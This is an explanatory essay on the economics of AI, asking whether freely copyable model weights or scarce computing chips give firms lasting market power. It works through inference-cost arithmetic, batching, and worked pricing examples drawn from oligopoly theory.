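# Copyable Model Weights and Scarce Computing Power as Sources of Market Power in AI

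## Model weights, computing power and market power: the basic terms

An AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a file of numbers. Producing the file can take thousands of specialised chips and months of work, but copying it costs almost nothing. Using the model costs money every time, because each answer takes up capacity on chips that other people also want. Economists and investors disagree about which of the two, the file or the chips, lets its owner charge high prices and decide who gets access for years rather than months.

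### Training, weights and inference

Training produces the file. A developer, meaning a company that trains models, has the software predict the next word in enormous amounts of text. After each batch of predictions, it slightly adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve later predictions. The industry calls this long first stage pre-training. The next stage, fine-tuning, is shorter and cheaper, and adapts the model to particular kinds of work. When training stops, the weights stop changing and the developer saves them.

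The file is large, but it can fit on a consumer hard drive. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, has 671 billion weights, and Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion (Taboga, 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*). At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 would take up 2.8 terabytes.

Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. The operator loads the weights into the memory of its chips, which then compute the answer one token at a time. A token is a unit of text about as long as a short word. Inference leaves the weights unchanged, but it uses chip time that is then unavailable to other customers.

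Ordinary software mostly lacks this second cost. Once a company has sold a word processor, the buyer's own computer runs it, and the seller pays nothing when the buyer writes another letter. In *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake*, Huang (2026), the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, contrasts "prerecorded" software with responses that a machine creates afresh each time. The difference is one of degree, since a web search uses server time too, but it is a large one. The investment firm Activant Capital estimates that inference takes about two thirds of all AI compute (the capacity of chips to do calculations), up from one third in 2023.

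Developers choose whether to release a model's weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, although, as Taboga notes, the training data and code may stay private. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and sells only the answers, usually at a price per million tokens. *The Inference Bottleneck*, a 2026 paper on competition law, points out that developers' public price lists mainly show this second form of access, in which customers buy tokens, speed and service features rather than weights.

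### Rivalry and excludability

Economists classify goods by whether they are rival and whether they are excludable. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1989), a paper on why economies grow, gives a classic definition of both terms. A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents another's, and excludable if its owner can stop others from using it. Rivalry depends only on technology, while excludability also depends on law. For example, computer code becomes excludable when encryption prevents copying or a court punishes it.

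| | Owner can exclude others | Owner cannot exclude others |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-rival** | Secret weights | Open weights; a published research idea |
| **Rival** | A chip-hour | (none of these four) |

A chip-hour, the use of one AI chip for one hour, is an ordinary private good, rival and excludable like a hotel room. Secret weights are non-rival, since a million people could use them without wearing them out, and only the developer's security and contracts keep them scarce. Open weights have lost that protection, in practice permanently, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Licences can restore a little of it. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, shut out companies with more than 700 million monthly users. A published research idea belongs in the same cell as open weights, although its readers still have to train a model before they can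 use it. The empty cell is for goods that are rival but non-excludable. Romer saw no interesting sense in which a good could be both, but other economists would put an overfished sea there.

Romer contrasted a design, which anyone can copy, with a person's ability to add, which is rival because it is tied to a human body. The person can be in only one place at a time, and training a second person costs as much as training the first. An AI model's ability to add is unusual because it can be copied like a design, but each working copy needs a chip to run on, much as a person's skill needs a body.

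### High fixed cost, cheap copies

Non-rival goods cause trouble for competition, and Romer explains why with a factory. A company spends 10,000 hours of engineering on the design of a disk drive, then builds a $10 million plant, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year. To double its output it needs a second plant and another 100 workers. It doesn't need a second design. In symbols, let output be F(A, X), where A is the non-rival input (the design) and X stands for all the rival inputs (plant and workers). Multiplying the rival inputs by some number λ multiplies output by the same number:

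F(A, λX) = λF(A, X)

If competition forces the price down to marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit, revenue exactly covers the plant and the wages, leaving nothing to pay for the design. If the company also paid for the design, A, according to what it adds to output, it would make a loss. So a private company will pay for a design only if it expects to sell above marginal cost for at least a while.

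The same argument applies to AI, with model weights as the design and chips as the plant. Twice as many chips can serve roughly twice as many tokens from the same weights, but if the price of tokens covers only the cost of the chips, nobody recovers the cost of training.

The standard account of how costs shape the AI industry is *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), written when the best model was a version of GPT-4. It separates a large fixed cost of pre-training, a smaller fixed cost of fine-tuning for each area of use, and a low variable cost of inference. It cites an estimate of $130 million for the compute that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. Such figures are rough, and Taboga quotes an estimate of $192 million for what appears to be the same model. High fixed costs and low variable costs produce economies of scale, because a company's training cost per customer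 falls as it gains customers. There are also economies of scope, because one model can edit prose, check code and plan holidays.

Korinek and Vipra nonetheless saw fierce competition in the market of 2024. By November of that year they counted 16 developers with models better than the original GPT-4, and they thought pricing was close to what economists call Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut one another until price meets marginal cost. They worried that if the cost of training the best models grows faster than the market, the market will be able to support fewer and fewer developers. They also described an "intelligence feedback loop", in which the developer with the best private model uses it to build the next one faster and extends its lead.

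By mid-2026, the concentration they feared had not clearly appeared among developers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. A developer that offered the best quality for a given price typically kept that position for only a few months. In the same policy brief, however, the OECD expects the risks to competition to intensify. The 2024 account's description of inference as a minor cost now looks less accurate. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, use far more tokens per task than chatbots do, and the OECD warns that the total cost of using AI may rise even as the price of a token falls.

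### What counts as market power

Market power here means the ability to hold price above marginal cost for a long time. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), which cover abuse of a dominant position, use a slightly different benchmark, the competitive price, but their definition also takes duration into account. Under the guidelines, a company that can profitably hold quality or innovation below the competitive level also has market power.

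The usual measure of the gap is the Lerner index, after the economist Abba Lerner, who proposed it in 1934:

L = (P − MC) / P

The Lerner index is L = (P − MC) / P, where P is the price and MC is the marginal cost. If a developer charges $10 for a million tokens and the extra chip time costs $4, then L = (10 − 4) / 10 = 0.6, so 60% of the price is markup. A seller with no power over price has an index of 0, and the index approaches 1 as marginal cost becomes very small relative to the price.

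A high Lerner index does not by itself prove market power. In *The Lerner Index of Monopoly Power*, Elzinga and Mills (2011) judge the index a better guide to a company's freedom in setting prices than to its ability to sustain monopoly prices. In a 1995 case against the film maker Kodak, the US Department of Justice argued that Kodak's film sold for twice its marginal cost, which gives an index of 0.5. Kodak had enormous expenses that short-run marginal cost left out, and Elzinga and Mills report that the judges did not accept such a markup as proof of market power. AI developers could make the same argument about the cost of training. Conversely, a company can be dominant while it is temporarily losing money, under the European Commission's guidelines.

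The better test is therefore how long the extra income lasts. When demand for chips jumps, chip rent (the price of one chip for one hour) rises, and chip owners collect a scarcity rent, which is income above cost that lasts only until supply catches up. A host (a company that runs models on chips and sells the output) may have to rent chips at the shortage price, so its Lerner index can be close to zero while the chips' owner earns high profits. Lasting market power requires a barrier that stops newcomers from adding supply. The European Commission lists patents, licensing requirements, economies of scale, privileged access to inputs and customer inertia among such barriers. It also cautions that a high market share in a fast-moving industry may be short-lived unless it has stayed stable.

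A shortage of chips is hard to distinguish from control over their supply, because new chip factories and data centres take years to build. A five-year shortage would feel much like a monopoly to buyers.

### The layers of the industry

Huang divides the AI industry into five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. The OECD leaves out energy and adds data. Neither list has a separate layer for hosts, but open weights make the distinction necessary because they allow one company to train a model and another to sell its output.

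| Layer | What it sells | Some current names | What makes entry hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | AI chips | Nvidia, AMD; TSMC, which manufactures for both | High fixed costs, long development times, customers' existing software |
| Clouds | Chip-hours in data centres | Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google, CoreWeave | Capital, sunk costs, the trouble of moving |
| Developers | Models, or access to them | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI | Training costs, data from users, reputation |
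| Hosts | Tokens from models they may not have trained | Together AI, Fireworks; most closed developers host their own | For open models, mainly getting chips |
| Applications | Finished products | ChatGPT, Claude Code, Microsoft Copilot | Habit, default settings, bundles with other products |

Some companies operate in several layers. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models and sells applications. Concentration differs widely between layers. According to figures the OECD cites, in 2023 Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, while three companies together had 74% of the cloud market. The phrase "those who hold the chips" can therefore refer to parties with different prospects, either Nvidia, which designs nearly all of the chips, or the many companies that own some and rent them out.

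### Two rival theses

The commodity thesis is that models will become interchangeable and the money will go to the owners of chips. If a downloadable model is nearly as good as the best secret one, any host can serve it, and hosts will undercut one another until the price of a token is little more than the cost of chip time. In an MIT Sloan article, Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue write that openness makes the software essentially free and creates pressure "akin to commodity markets". One customer, the head of a start-up, said in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) that some open models were as good as the expensive ones, and that the risk of businesses switching was "existential". In *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI*, Marty and Warin (2025) reach a related conclusion from the supply side, that computing power and data are the decisive assets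 and clever algorithms give only a temporary advantage.

The commodity thesis, that cheap models make chip owners rich, holds only if chips stay scarce. If chip supply caught up with demand, competition would drive down chip rent too, and most of the gain would go to users. Huang argues that good open models raise the demand for chips. This is plausible, but he sells chips and benefits if customers believe it.

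The opposing view, the closed-model thesis, is that the best models will stay secret and ahead of the rest, and that their developers will keep the profit. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, argued a version of this in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. According to a summary on Stellar Moments, he expects a market of three or four developers, with very high barriers to entry and products that differ more than cloud services do. He compared the result to a Cournot oligopoly, a market in which a few companies each decide how much to supply and the price settles above cost.

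In Amodei's figures, as reported by the AI education company SmarterX, about half of compute would go to training and half to inference, and inference would earn a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers) of roughly 75%. A developer that spent $50 million on each would then have revenue of $200 million, leaving $100 million after both bills, before salaries and other expenses. The markup would more than pay for training, which the commodity thesis denies. Paul Roetzer of SmarterX doubts that such a margin could last once older chips can run models that are good enough for most work. Press reports collected by Dubach in *AI Models Are the New Rebar* put OpenAI's gross margin for 2025 at about 33%, far below 75% and down from 40% the year before. Those figures do not come from audited accounts, and one company's year of rapid growth is weak evidence about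 where the industry's margins will settle.

Much of the disagreement is about how far the best open-weight model trails the best closed one and how long chips will stay scarce, both of which could change. Both camps may also be wrong about where market power comes from. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note, holds that a lead on tests of ability loses half its value in six to twelve months, while the cost to customers of switching supplier persists. Taboga similarly expects open models to move profits around the industry without eliminating them, and to favour companies with distribution, trusted contracts and enough capacity to serve their users. Soon after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, for example, demand exceeded what its chips could serve, and it had to stop taking new subscribers for a time.

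## What it costs to run a copied model

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but few people own a machine that can run it. The cost of running a copy depends on how many chips it occupies, how much those chips cost to rent, and how many tokens they produce in an hour. The number of tokens per hour varies most, because it depends on how many people share the same chips.

### Fitting the weights into memory

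A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights sit in the fast memory attached to the chips. The space it needs is the number of weights times the bytes that each weight takes up. Developers can round weights off to save space, and according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's technical summary, its weights have about four bits each, or half a byte:

2.8 trillion weights × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

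An AI server usually holds eight chips, and Kimi K3 doesn't fit on eight of Nvidia's B200s. The cloud company Hyperstack measured the model's file at 1.56 terabytes, which is larger than the estimate, partly because the four-bit format adds a scaling factor for each block of weights. Nvidia lists 1,440 gigabytes of memory for its eight-chip B200 server, or 180 per chip. Suppliers often list the chip at 192 gigabytes, but even then eight would have only 1,536. Serving the model takes at least two B200 servers or one server with eight B300s, which have 288 gigabytes each, according to Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero*, a small host's account of setting it up.

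That minimum leaves limited room for users, because the chips also need working memory, called the KV cache, for the text each user has sent and received. Nvidia's setup instructions for Kimi K3 use 16 GB200 or GB300 chips per copy, or 32 of the older H200s. Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more chips, according to Northflank (2026), another cloud company.

Rounding a model's weights to fewer bits can halve the number of servers needed to run it. Qwen3.8, an open-weight model with 2.4 trillion weights, needs at least two B300 servers in its standard form but only one when compressed to four bits per weight, according to vLLM (2026), a project that makes free software for running models. At one byte per weight, the model would take up 2,400 gigabytes, just over the 2,304 gigabytes of memory in one server.

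### Why hosts serve many users at once

For every token a model writes, the chips read weights from memory and do arithmetic with them. Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its weights belong to groups called experts, and only 16 of its 896 experts are used for any one token. Those 16 experts and the parts that every token uses contain 104 billion weights in total. Each weight takes up half a byte, so the chips read 52 gigabytes to produce one token.

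Batching means processing many users' next tokens together, so that the chips read each weight once and use it for every token that needs it. A host that serves only one person wastes most of the value of each read. In an April 2026 blackboard lecture on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Reiner Pope, the head of the chip start-up MatX, said that serving users without batching can cost a thousand times as much.

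The saving comes more slowly in a mixture-of-experts model, because different users' tokens go to different experts. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives a formula for the share of experts that a batch of b users will need, if tokens spread evenly and s is the number of experts divided by the number active:

share of experts read = 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

For Kimi K3, s is 896 ÷ 16 = 56, which gives the following results.

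| Users served at once | Share of experts read | Weights read per token produced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 52 GB |
| 100 | 84% | 12 GB |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 1.4 GB |

Batching stops helping when the arithmetic takes as long as reading the model's weights from memory. By Pope's rule of thumb, this happens at about 300 users times the ratio of total to active weights. A model with a ratio of 8 therefore needs about 2,400 users at once, and Kimi K3, with a ratio of 27, needs about 8,000. Hosts reach the limit with fewer users in practice because their chips also do arithmetic to process users' input.

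Users also cannot share working memory, because each has a different text. Erdil calculates the cost of reading this memory for Mistral Large 2, an open-weight model from 2024. With a text of 100,000 tokens, the chips read 36 gigabytes of one user's working memory for every new token. At $2 per chip-hour, this comes to about $6 per million new tokens before any other cost, and a bigger batch does not reduce it. DeepSeek-V3 needs about a sixth as much working memory per token of text.

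Processing more requests at once makes a model cheaper to run but slower for each user. Zhuang, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, ran 2,993 medical requests through a small model on two chips. When they raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 128, the total time fell from 1,387 seconds to 378, cutting the cost by almost three quarters. But each user's text arrived at 7 tokens per second, down from 31. The trade-off is similar for a very large model. In SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300*, a set of tests from August 2026, each chip handled 7,855 tokens per second when every user got 30 per second, but only 2,027 when every user got 200. Some companies offer customers this choice through a fast mode that costs six times as much for 2.5 times the speed.

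There is a limit to how fast a model can run for one user, however much the customer spends. Sixteen B200s could in theory read 52 gigabytes in about 0.4 milliseconds. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports 118 tokens per second for one user on 16 GB300s, a closely related chip, or about 8.5 milliseconds per token. Communication between chips probably accounts for much of the difference. Each chip holds part of the model, and in the designs that Erdil analysed, the chips must exchange results about four times in every layer before they can continue. Kimi K3 has 93 layers, so it would need about 370 exchanges. At 10 to 20 microseconds each, in line with Erdil's figures for older chips, these would take 4 to 7 milliseconds. Hosts avoid part of the delay with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. This raised vLLM's speed to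 370 tokens per second.

### A theory of what a token costs

Erdil's paper turns these pieces into a general model of cost. Its inputs are the design of the AI model (layers, total and active weights, bytes per weight, length of text) and the properties of the chip (arithmetic speed, memory speed, communication speed and delay, hourly rent). The core is one equation:

time per token = communication time + the larger of (bytes read ÷ memory speed) and (operations ÷ arithmetic speed)

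The chip time per token is the time it takes to generate one token for every user in the batch, multiplied by the number of chips and divided by the number of users. Multiplying that by the rental price of a chip gives the cost per token. Erdil then searches over numbers of chips and batch sizes for the lowest cost at each speed, which gives a curve of possible offers from slow and cheap to fast and expensive. To guess which offer a host will choose, Erdil assumes that customers value a token more the faster it arrives, and that hosts pick the point that gives customers the most value per dollar.

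These are some of the results for the H100, an older Nvidia chip, at $2 per hour.

| Model | Tokens per second per user | Cost per million tokens | Chips | Users at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 107 | $0.27 | 7 | 136 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 61 | $1.31 | 8 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 116 | $1.10 | 54 | 247 |
| GPT-4 (rumoured design) | 61 | $4.53 | 100 | 213 |

DeepSeek-V3 has far more weights than Llama 3.1 405B, yet it produces tokens more cheaply and almost twice as fast because its mixture-of-experts design uses only about 37 billion weights for each token. To reach that cost, the host needs 54 chips and 247 simultaneous users, compared with 8 chips and 58 users for the Llama model. Mixture-of-experts designs therefore lower the unit cost for hosts that already have plenty of traffic, but raise the scale a newcomer needs to match that cost. Most of the largest open-weight models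 now use this design.

In 2024 the host Fireworks sold Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens per second for $0.20 per million tokens, and Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens per second for $0.90. Under a simplified version of Erdil's model, both speeds were within a factor of two of the highest possible, and both prices were less than twice the cost of renting the chips. Erdil's full model at first fitted worse, because the leading host offered Llama 3 70B faster at its price than the model allowed, but adding speculative decoding to the model removed the conflict.

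The model's curve matches the facts without any fitting to data, but Erdil chose the value that customers place on speed so that the predicted offers would resemble real ones. The predicted offers are therefore weaker evidence than the curve, although the paper's conclusion says that the model matches the facts without any fitting.

Market prices offer a rough independent check on the theoretical cost. MIRI's *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025) found that the cheapest hosts charged $0.20 per million tokens for Llama 3.1 70B and $0.90 for the 405B model, for a mix of three input tokens to each output token. Input is cheaper to process, by about a factor of three according to Erdil, because the chips can work on all of it in parallel. On that basis the same mix would cost about $0.14 and $0.66, so the cheapest hosts charged around 1.4 times the theoretical cost and the median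 host about five times. MIRI suggests that possible reasons include differences in speed and reliability, existing contracts, and customers who don't shop around.

Estimates of this kind are probably too low. In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026), Epoch AI, where Erdil wrote the paper, compared a similar theory with tests of recent chips and found that it overestimated their output fivefold on average. The theory left out communication between chips, which Erdil includes, and the error was smaller in tests with high output. Finn reports in *Inference Arithmetic* that real systems reach 20% to 50% of their theoretical peak. A host with ordinary engineers might therefore pay two to five times the ideal cost.

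### From chip rent to the cost of a token

Anyone who has measured a system's output can skip the theory and use a simple formula:

cost per million tokens = chip rent per hour ÷ millions of tokens produced per chip-hour

In Erdil's example, 54 chips serve 247 users, each at 116 tokens per second, which is about 1.9 million tokens per chip-hour. At $2 per chip-hour, a million tokens cost about $1.05, which matches the $1.10 in the table apart from rounding.

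For Kimi K3, SemiAnalysis measured 6,083 tokens per second per B300 chip when each user got 50 tokens per second, or 21.9 million tokens per chip-hour. The table below applies two rents and two rates of utilisation, meaning the share of the chips' capacity that paying work fills. SemiAnalysis uses $3.00 per chip-hour as a retail rate, while Spheron (2026), a cloud marketplace, was asking $53.92 per hour for eight B300s on 12 November, or $6.74 each.

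| Rent per chip-hour | Cost per million tokens at 100% utilisation | Cost per million tokens at 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $0.14 | $0.27 |
| $6.74 | $0.31 | $0.62 |

The cost of running the same weights on the same chips with the same software varies more than fourfold. A host pays for chips by the hour whether or not customers use them, so leaving half the capacity idle raises the cost per unit of output as much as doubling the rent would. Hosts therefore offer discounts for work that can wait, which they can run in large batches when demand is low. Anthropic has reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours for the same reason.

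These costs are far lower than Moonshot AI's price of $15 per million output tokens, but SemiAnalysis counts every token that passes through the system, including input. In its tests, which imitate coding agents, nearly all tokens are input, and the system has already processed most of that input in an earlier step. Output tokens take much more chip time each, so the gap between these costs and the price doesn't measure Moonshot AI's profit.

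### One copy on a desk, millions of users in a data centre

In October 2026 Meta released an open-weight model with 816 billion weights, of which 42 billion are active. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) advertises that it runs on Apple's Mac Studio desktop computers. Slashdot's *Meta and Apple Bring Muse Spark Open AI Model to Mac Studio* (2026) says this takes two machines with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At one byte per weight, the model needs 816 gigabytes, which fits in their combined 1,024. Running a copy on desktop computers may be very valuable to someone who wants privacy or assurance that no company can cut off access. But it is a poor way to serve the public, because a desktop machine can't batch requests from thousands of users.

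A test by the cloud company Lambda suggests what it costs to run a large model on a small scale. Lambda ran Kimi K3 on 16 B200s with 32 simultaneous requests, and the system produced 298 output tokens per second, about 9 per user. If each chip rented for $3.00 per hour, 1.07 million output tokens would cost $48, or about $45 per million. That is three times Moonshot AI's list price for output, although Moonshot AI charges separately for input. Lambda was showing customers how to set the model up, and better software would surely produce many more tokens with the same chips. But most organisations that download a model will start with a similar setup.

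Large hosts have advantages besides bigger batches. Their customers are in different time zones, so their chips stay busy for more of the day. MIRI points out that a team that speeds up the software by 20% pays for itself only if the host has a lot of traffic. The largest hosts can also design their own chips. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, describes Microsoft's planned Maia 300 inference chip as an attempt to lower the cost of each answer and depend less on Nvidia.

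Newer hardware also lowers the cost of running a model. Erdil found that each generation of Nvidia chips up to the H100 raised speed by only about 25% at a given cost per token, but Nvidia now advertises up to ten times lower cost per token for its GB300 racks than for H200 servers. This is a vendor's best case, but there is good reason to expect a large gain for models with many experts, because tokens constantly have to travel to whichever chip holds the right expert. A GB300 rack connects 72 chips at full speed, whereas H200 servers have eight chips each and slower links between servers. The hosting company Baseten chose GB300 racks for Kimi K3. An organisation with old chips can run the same file, but at a much higher cost.

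Batching gives larger hosts a cost advantage only up to a point. In Epoch AI's calculation for Kimi K2.6, Kimi K3's smaller predecessor, about 870 users keep a rack of 72 GB200 chips fully busy, and a host with more users adds racks at the same unit cost. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Pope estimated that an efficient system produces about 128,000 tokens per second, roughly a thousandth of the traffic that Google had reported for its Gemini models. That is a lot of traffic for a start-up, but dozens of companies could easily reach it. Batching can therefore shut out hobbyists and small offices, but it can't by itself reduce the market to one or two hosts.

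### Long tasks use more chip time

The cost of a job also depends on how many tokens it takes, and that number has grown because reasoning models write long chains of intermediate text before they answer. In the medical test by Zhuang and colleagues, a reasoning model wrote 3.4 million tokens and cost $3.47 to run, while its successor wrote 0.8 million and cost $0.34. The extra tokens explain about a fourfold difference in cost. Batching explains part of the rest, since the researchers ran the reasoning model with 16 simultaneous requests and the successor with 48, but even at 48 the reasoning model cost about $2.60. The reasoning model also scored lower, so the extra text was wasted on these tasks, though it may be worth paying for on harder ones.

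Agents use even more tokens because they call the model repeatedly. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models and hardware, recorded coding agents that took up to 200 turns to finish a job and averaged about 27,000 input tokens per request. At that average, a 200-turn job would involve 5.4 million input tokens. An ordinary query has about 6,000, according to figures that Epoch AI cites. Most of an agent's input repeats earlier turns, and SemiAnalysis' *A Brief Overview of Agentic Workloads* explains that a host can avoid processing it again if the results are still in working memory. But other users can't use that memory in the meantime, and the chips have to reread it for every new token.

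Each user takes up more of a chip's capacity when inputs are long. When Epoch AI raised the input from 8,000 to 25,000 tokens, the number of users who would keep a rack fully busy fell from about 870 to 130. A small host therefore needs fewer customers to use its chips efficiently, but each customer costs far more to serve.

Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens the world's Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips could produce running Kimi K2.6. At the end of 2025 there were about 3.4 million of these chips, roughly 40% of all AI computing capacity. They could produce 20 billion output tokens per second if inputs were short, but only 500 million, a fortieth as many, if every request came with 128,000 tokens of input.

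Copying the weights again doesn't raise these limits. If each copy of Kimi K3 needs at least eight GB300s, the 1.5 million GB300s that existed at the end of 2025 could hold fewer than 190,000 copies, even if they ran nothing else. A single heavy user can also occupy many chips. Apple reportedly lets some of its software engineers use up to $300 of tokens a day, which Epoch AI calculates would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. Running nonstop at the speed in Lambda's test, its 16 chips would produce about 26 million tokens a day from the larger Kimi K3, enough for one such engineer.

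Epoch AI expects the capacity to run a model of fixed size to grow about 3.4-fold a year, while token use has been growing about tenfold a year. The comparison is rough because the usage figures combine small and large models, and small models keep improving. A task that needs a model the size of Kimi K3 today may run on a much smaller one in a year or two, using a fraction of the chip time.

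## Who gains when the model is free to copy and chips are scarce

A pricing example with illustrative dollar values shows how chip owners, developers and buyers divide the value of an AI model. Many hosts sell the output of an open model, which competes with a closed model whose output only its developer sells. All buyers are alike and can switch models at no cost. A million tokens from the open model are worth $6 to a buyer and take half a chip-hour to produce. A million from the closed model are worth $10 and take a full chip-hour. Real models need much less chip time, but round numbers simplify the arithmetic.

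The hosts undercut one another until the price of the open model equals the cost of the chips. The closed developer can charge at most $4 more, because the extra quality is worth $4 to a buyer.

open price = 0.5 × chip rent

highest closed price = open price + $4

closed markup = highest closed price − chip rent = $4 − 0.5 × chip rent

| Chip rent per hour | Open price | Highest closed price | Closed model's chip cost | Closed markup |
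|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $1.50 | $5.50 | $3.00 | $2.50 |
| $6 | $3.00 | $7.00 | $6.00 | $1.00 |
| $8 | $4.00 | $8.00 | $8.00 | $0 |

When chip rent doubles from $3 to $6, the closed developer pays $3 more for chips but can raise its price by only $1.50, so its markup falls from $2.50 to $1 per million tokens. The markup also has to pay for training. To recover the cost of a $1 billion training run, the developer must sell 400 trillion tokens at the old markup or 1,000 trillion at the new one.

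The markup shrinks only because the closed model needs more chips than the open one. If both need half a chip-hour, the closed developer's cost falls to $1.50, $3 and $4 at the three rents, and its markup stays at $4 until rent reaches $12. At that rent, the open model costs as much as it is worth and no longer limits the closed price. If the closed model needs only a quarter of a chip-hour, its developer gains from a shortage because the markup rises from $4.75 at a rent of $3 to $6 at a rent of $8.

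It isn't obvious which case is realistic. Closed models may be larger, but Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, a commentary on the release of Kimi K3, says Kimi reportedly uses far more tokens than OpenAI's Sol model for the same work. The comparison should therefore be per finished task rather than per token. According to the commentary, Anthropic and OpenAI probably have among the lowest costs for the highest-quality work, though it offers no measurements.

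In the original example, the buyer, the developer and the chip owner divide the closed model's $10 of value. At a rent of $3, the buyer keeps $4.50, the developer $2.50 and the chip owner $3. At a rent of $8, the buyer keeps $2, the developer nothing and the chip owner $8. If owning and running the chip costs $2 per hour, the scarcity rent rises from $1 to $6. The developer earns its income from the quality premium, the $4 of extra value, and can lose that premium to chip owners.

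### Where scarce chips go

When chips are scarce, they go to whoever can earn the most per chip-hour. The open model produces $12 of value per chip-hour ($6 ÷ 0.5) and the closed model $10 ($10 ÷ 1). The open model's hosts can therefore outbid the closed model's developer for chips, even though buyers prefer the closed model. If both models needed half a chip-hour, the closed model would produce $20 per chip-hour and its developer could outbid the hosts.

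Now suppose 1,000 buyers each want a million tokens per hour, and no bidder is large enough to influence chip rent. Serving everyone with the closed model takes 1,000 chips. With only 750 chips, half the buyers have to use the open model, and rent settles at $8, where buyers are indifferent between the two models. With 400 chips, hosts can serve 800 buyers with the open model, nobody uses the closed one, and rent rises to $12. Buyers then pay $6, the full amount the open model is worth to them, so the chip owners collect all of the value.

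A closed model that needs only half a chip-hour does much better with the same 400 chips. Its developer has to bid just over $12 per chip-hour to beat the hosts, so it pays about $6 for chips and sells at $10. It keeps the $4 quality premium only while no competitor matches its quality. If a second developer has an equally good closed model, the two will bid rent up to $20 and the chip owners will get the premium. If chips are plentiful, the two developers will undercut each other and buyers will get the premium.

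Garicano and Saa-Requejo worry mainly about this in *Three theses on AI value capture*, an essay on where AI's profits will go. They see only small gaps between the leading closed models and describe developers as caught between customers who can leave instantly and suppliers with monopolies.

Chips seem to move toward the models that earn the most from them. SpaceXAI and Meta train their own models, but according to Stratechery they also sell computing capacity to Anthropic, which can pay a high price because its tokens sell for more. But Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC ration orders instead of charging as much as the shortage would allow, because they want the market to grow. Customers who get an allocation then collect part of the scarcity rent.

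This makes company accounts harder to interpret. Suppose the closed developer signed a long contract for chips at $3 per hour, and the market rent is now $8. Each chip produces a million tokens an hour, which the developer sells for $8, reporting a markup of $5. It could have earned the same $5 by renting out the chips, so the profit comes from the contract, not the model.

### Why identical products can sell above cost

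Hosts of the same open model don't necessarily compete its price down to cost. Kreps and Scheinkman (1983), in *Quantity Precommitment and Bertrand Competition Yield Cournot Outcomes*, studied two companies that sell identical products. The companies first choose how much capacity to build, then see each other's choice and set prices. They compete on price, as in Bertrand's theory, but end up with the higher price of a Cournot oligopoly.

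Suppose the market price in dollars is 12 minus the number of units on sale, and each unit of capacity costs $3. With demand p = a − q and unit cost b, the two theories predict:

Bertrand price = b = $3

Cournot price = (a + 2b) / 3 = (12 + 6) / 3 = $6

Each company builds three units and sells them at $6. A company that cut its price would attract customers it couldn't serve. If it raised its price to $7, it would sell only two units, and its revenue would fall from $18 to $14. Building a fourth unit would lower the market price to $5 and the company's profit from $9 to $8. The result holds even if capacity is cheap, as long as an extra unit costs something. If the companies build too much, they can't settle on a single price, so they vary their prices unpredictably, and the larger company tends to charge more.

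Prices fall as the number of companies grows. Kreps and Scheinkman proved their result for two companies, but Cournot's general formula for n companies, (a + nb) / (n + 1), gives a price of $4.80 with four and $3.43 with twenty. If three or four closed developers survive, as Amodei expects, they could hold prices well above cost even if their models were interchangeable, while twenty hosts of one open model could not.

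The timing of capacity decisions also matters. A host that rents chips by the hour can add capacity after it sees demand, which is close to what Bertrand assumed. A developer that orders data centres years ahead is closer to the companies in the 1983 paper. Some hosts may be moving in that direction. According to The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips*, start-ups that used to lease all their capacity are finding it harder to get enough, and some now buy chips.

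Profits from limited capacity can outlast a shortage, unlike scarcity rents. In the Kreps and Scheinkman model, the companies choose not to build more capacity, so the profits last as long as newcomers stay out.

Kreps and Scheinkman did not intend their model to describe any real industry accurately, and they note that real competition has more than two stages. They also assume that when the cheaper company sells out, the customers it serves are those who benefit most from buying there. Their result depends on this assumption, which fits AI services poorly. When Moonshot AI ran out of capacity, it turned away new subscribers regardless of how much they would have paid.

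### How unsold open models limit prices

At a chip rent of $3, the closed developer in the example can charge $5.50 per million tokens, compared with $10 if the open model didn't exist. If it charges one cent less than $5.50, every buyer chooses the closed model. The open model then saves buyers about $4.50 even though none of them use it. The analyst Patience makes the same point about real open-weight models: "they don't need to win market share to set the price."

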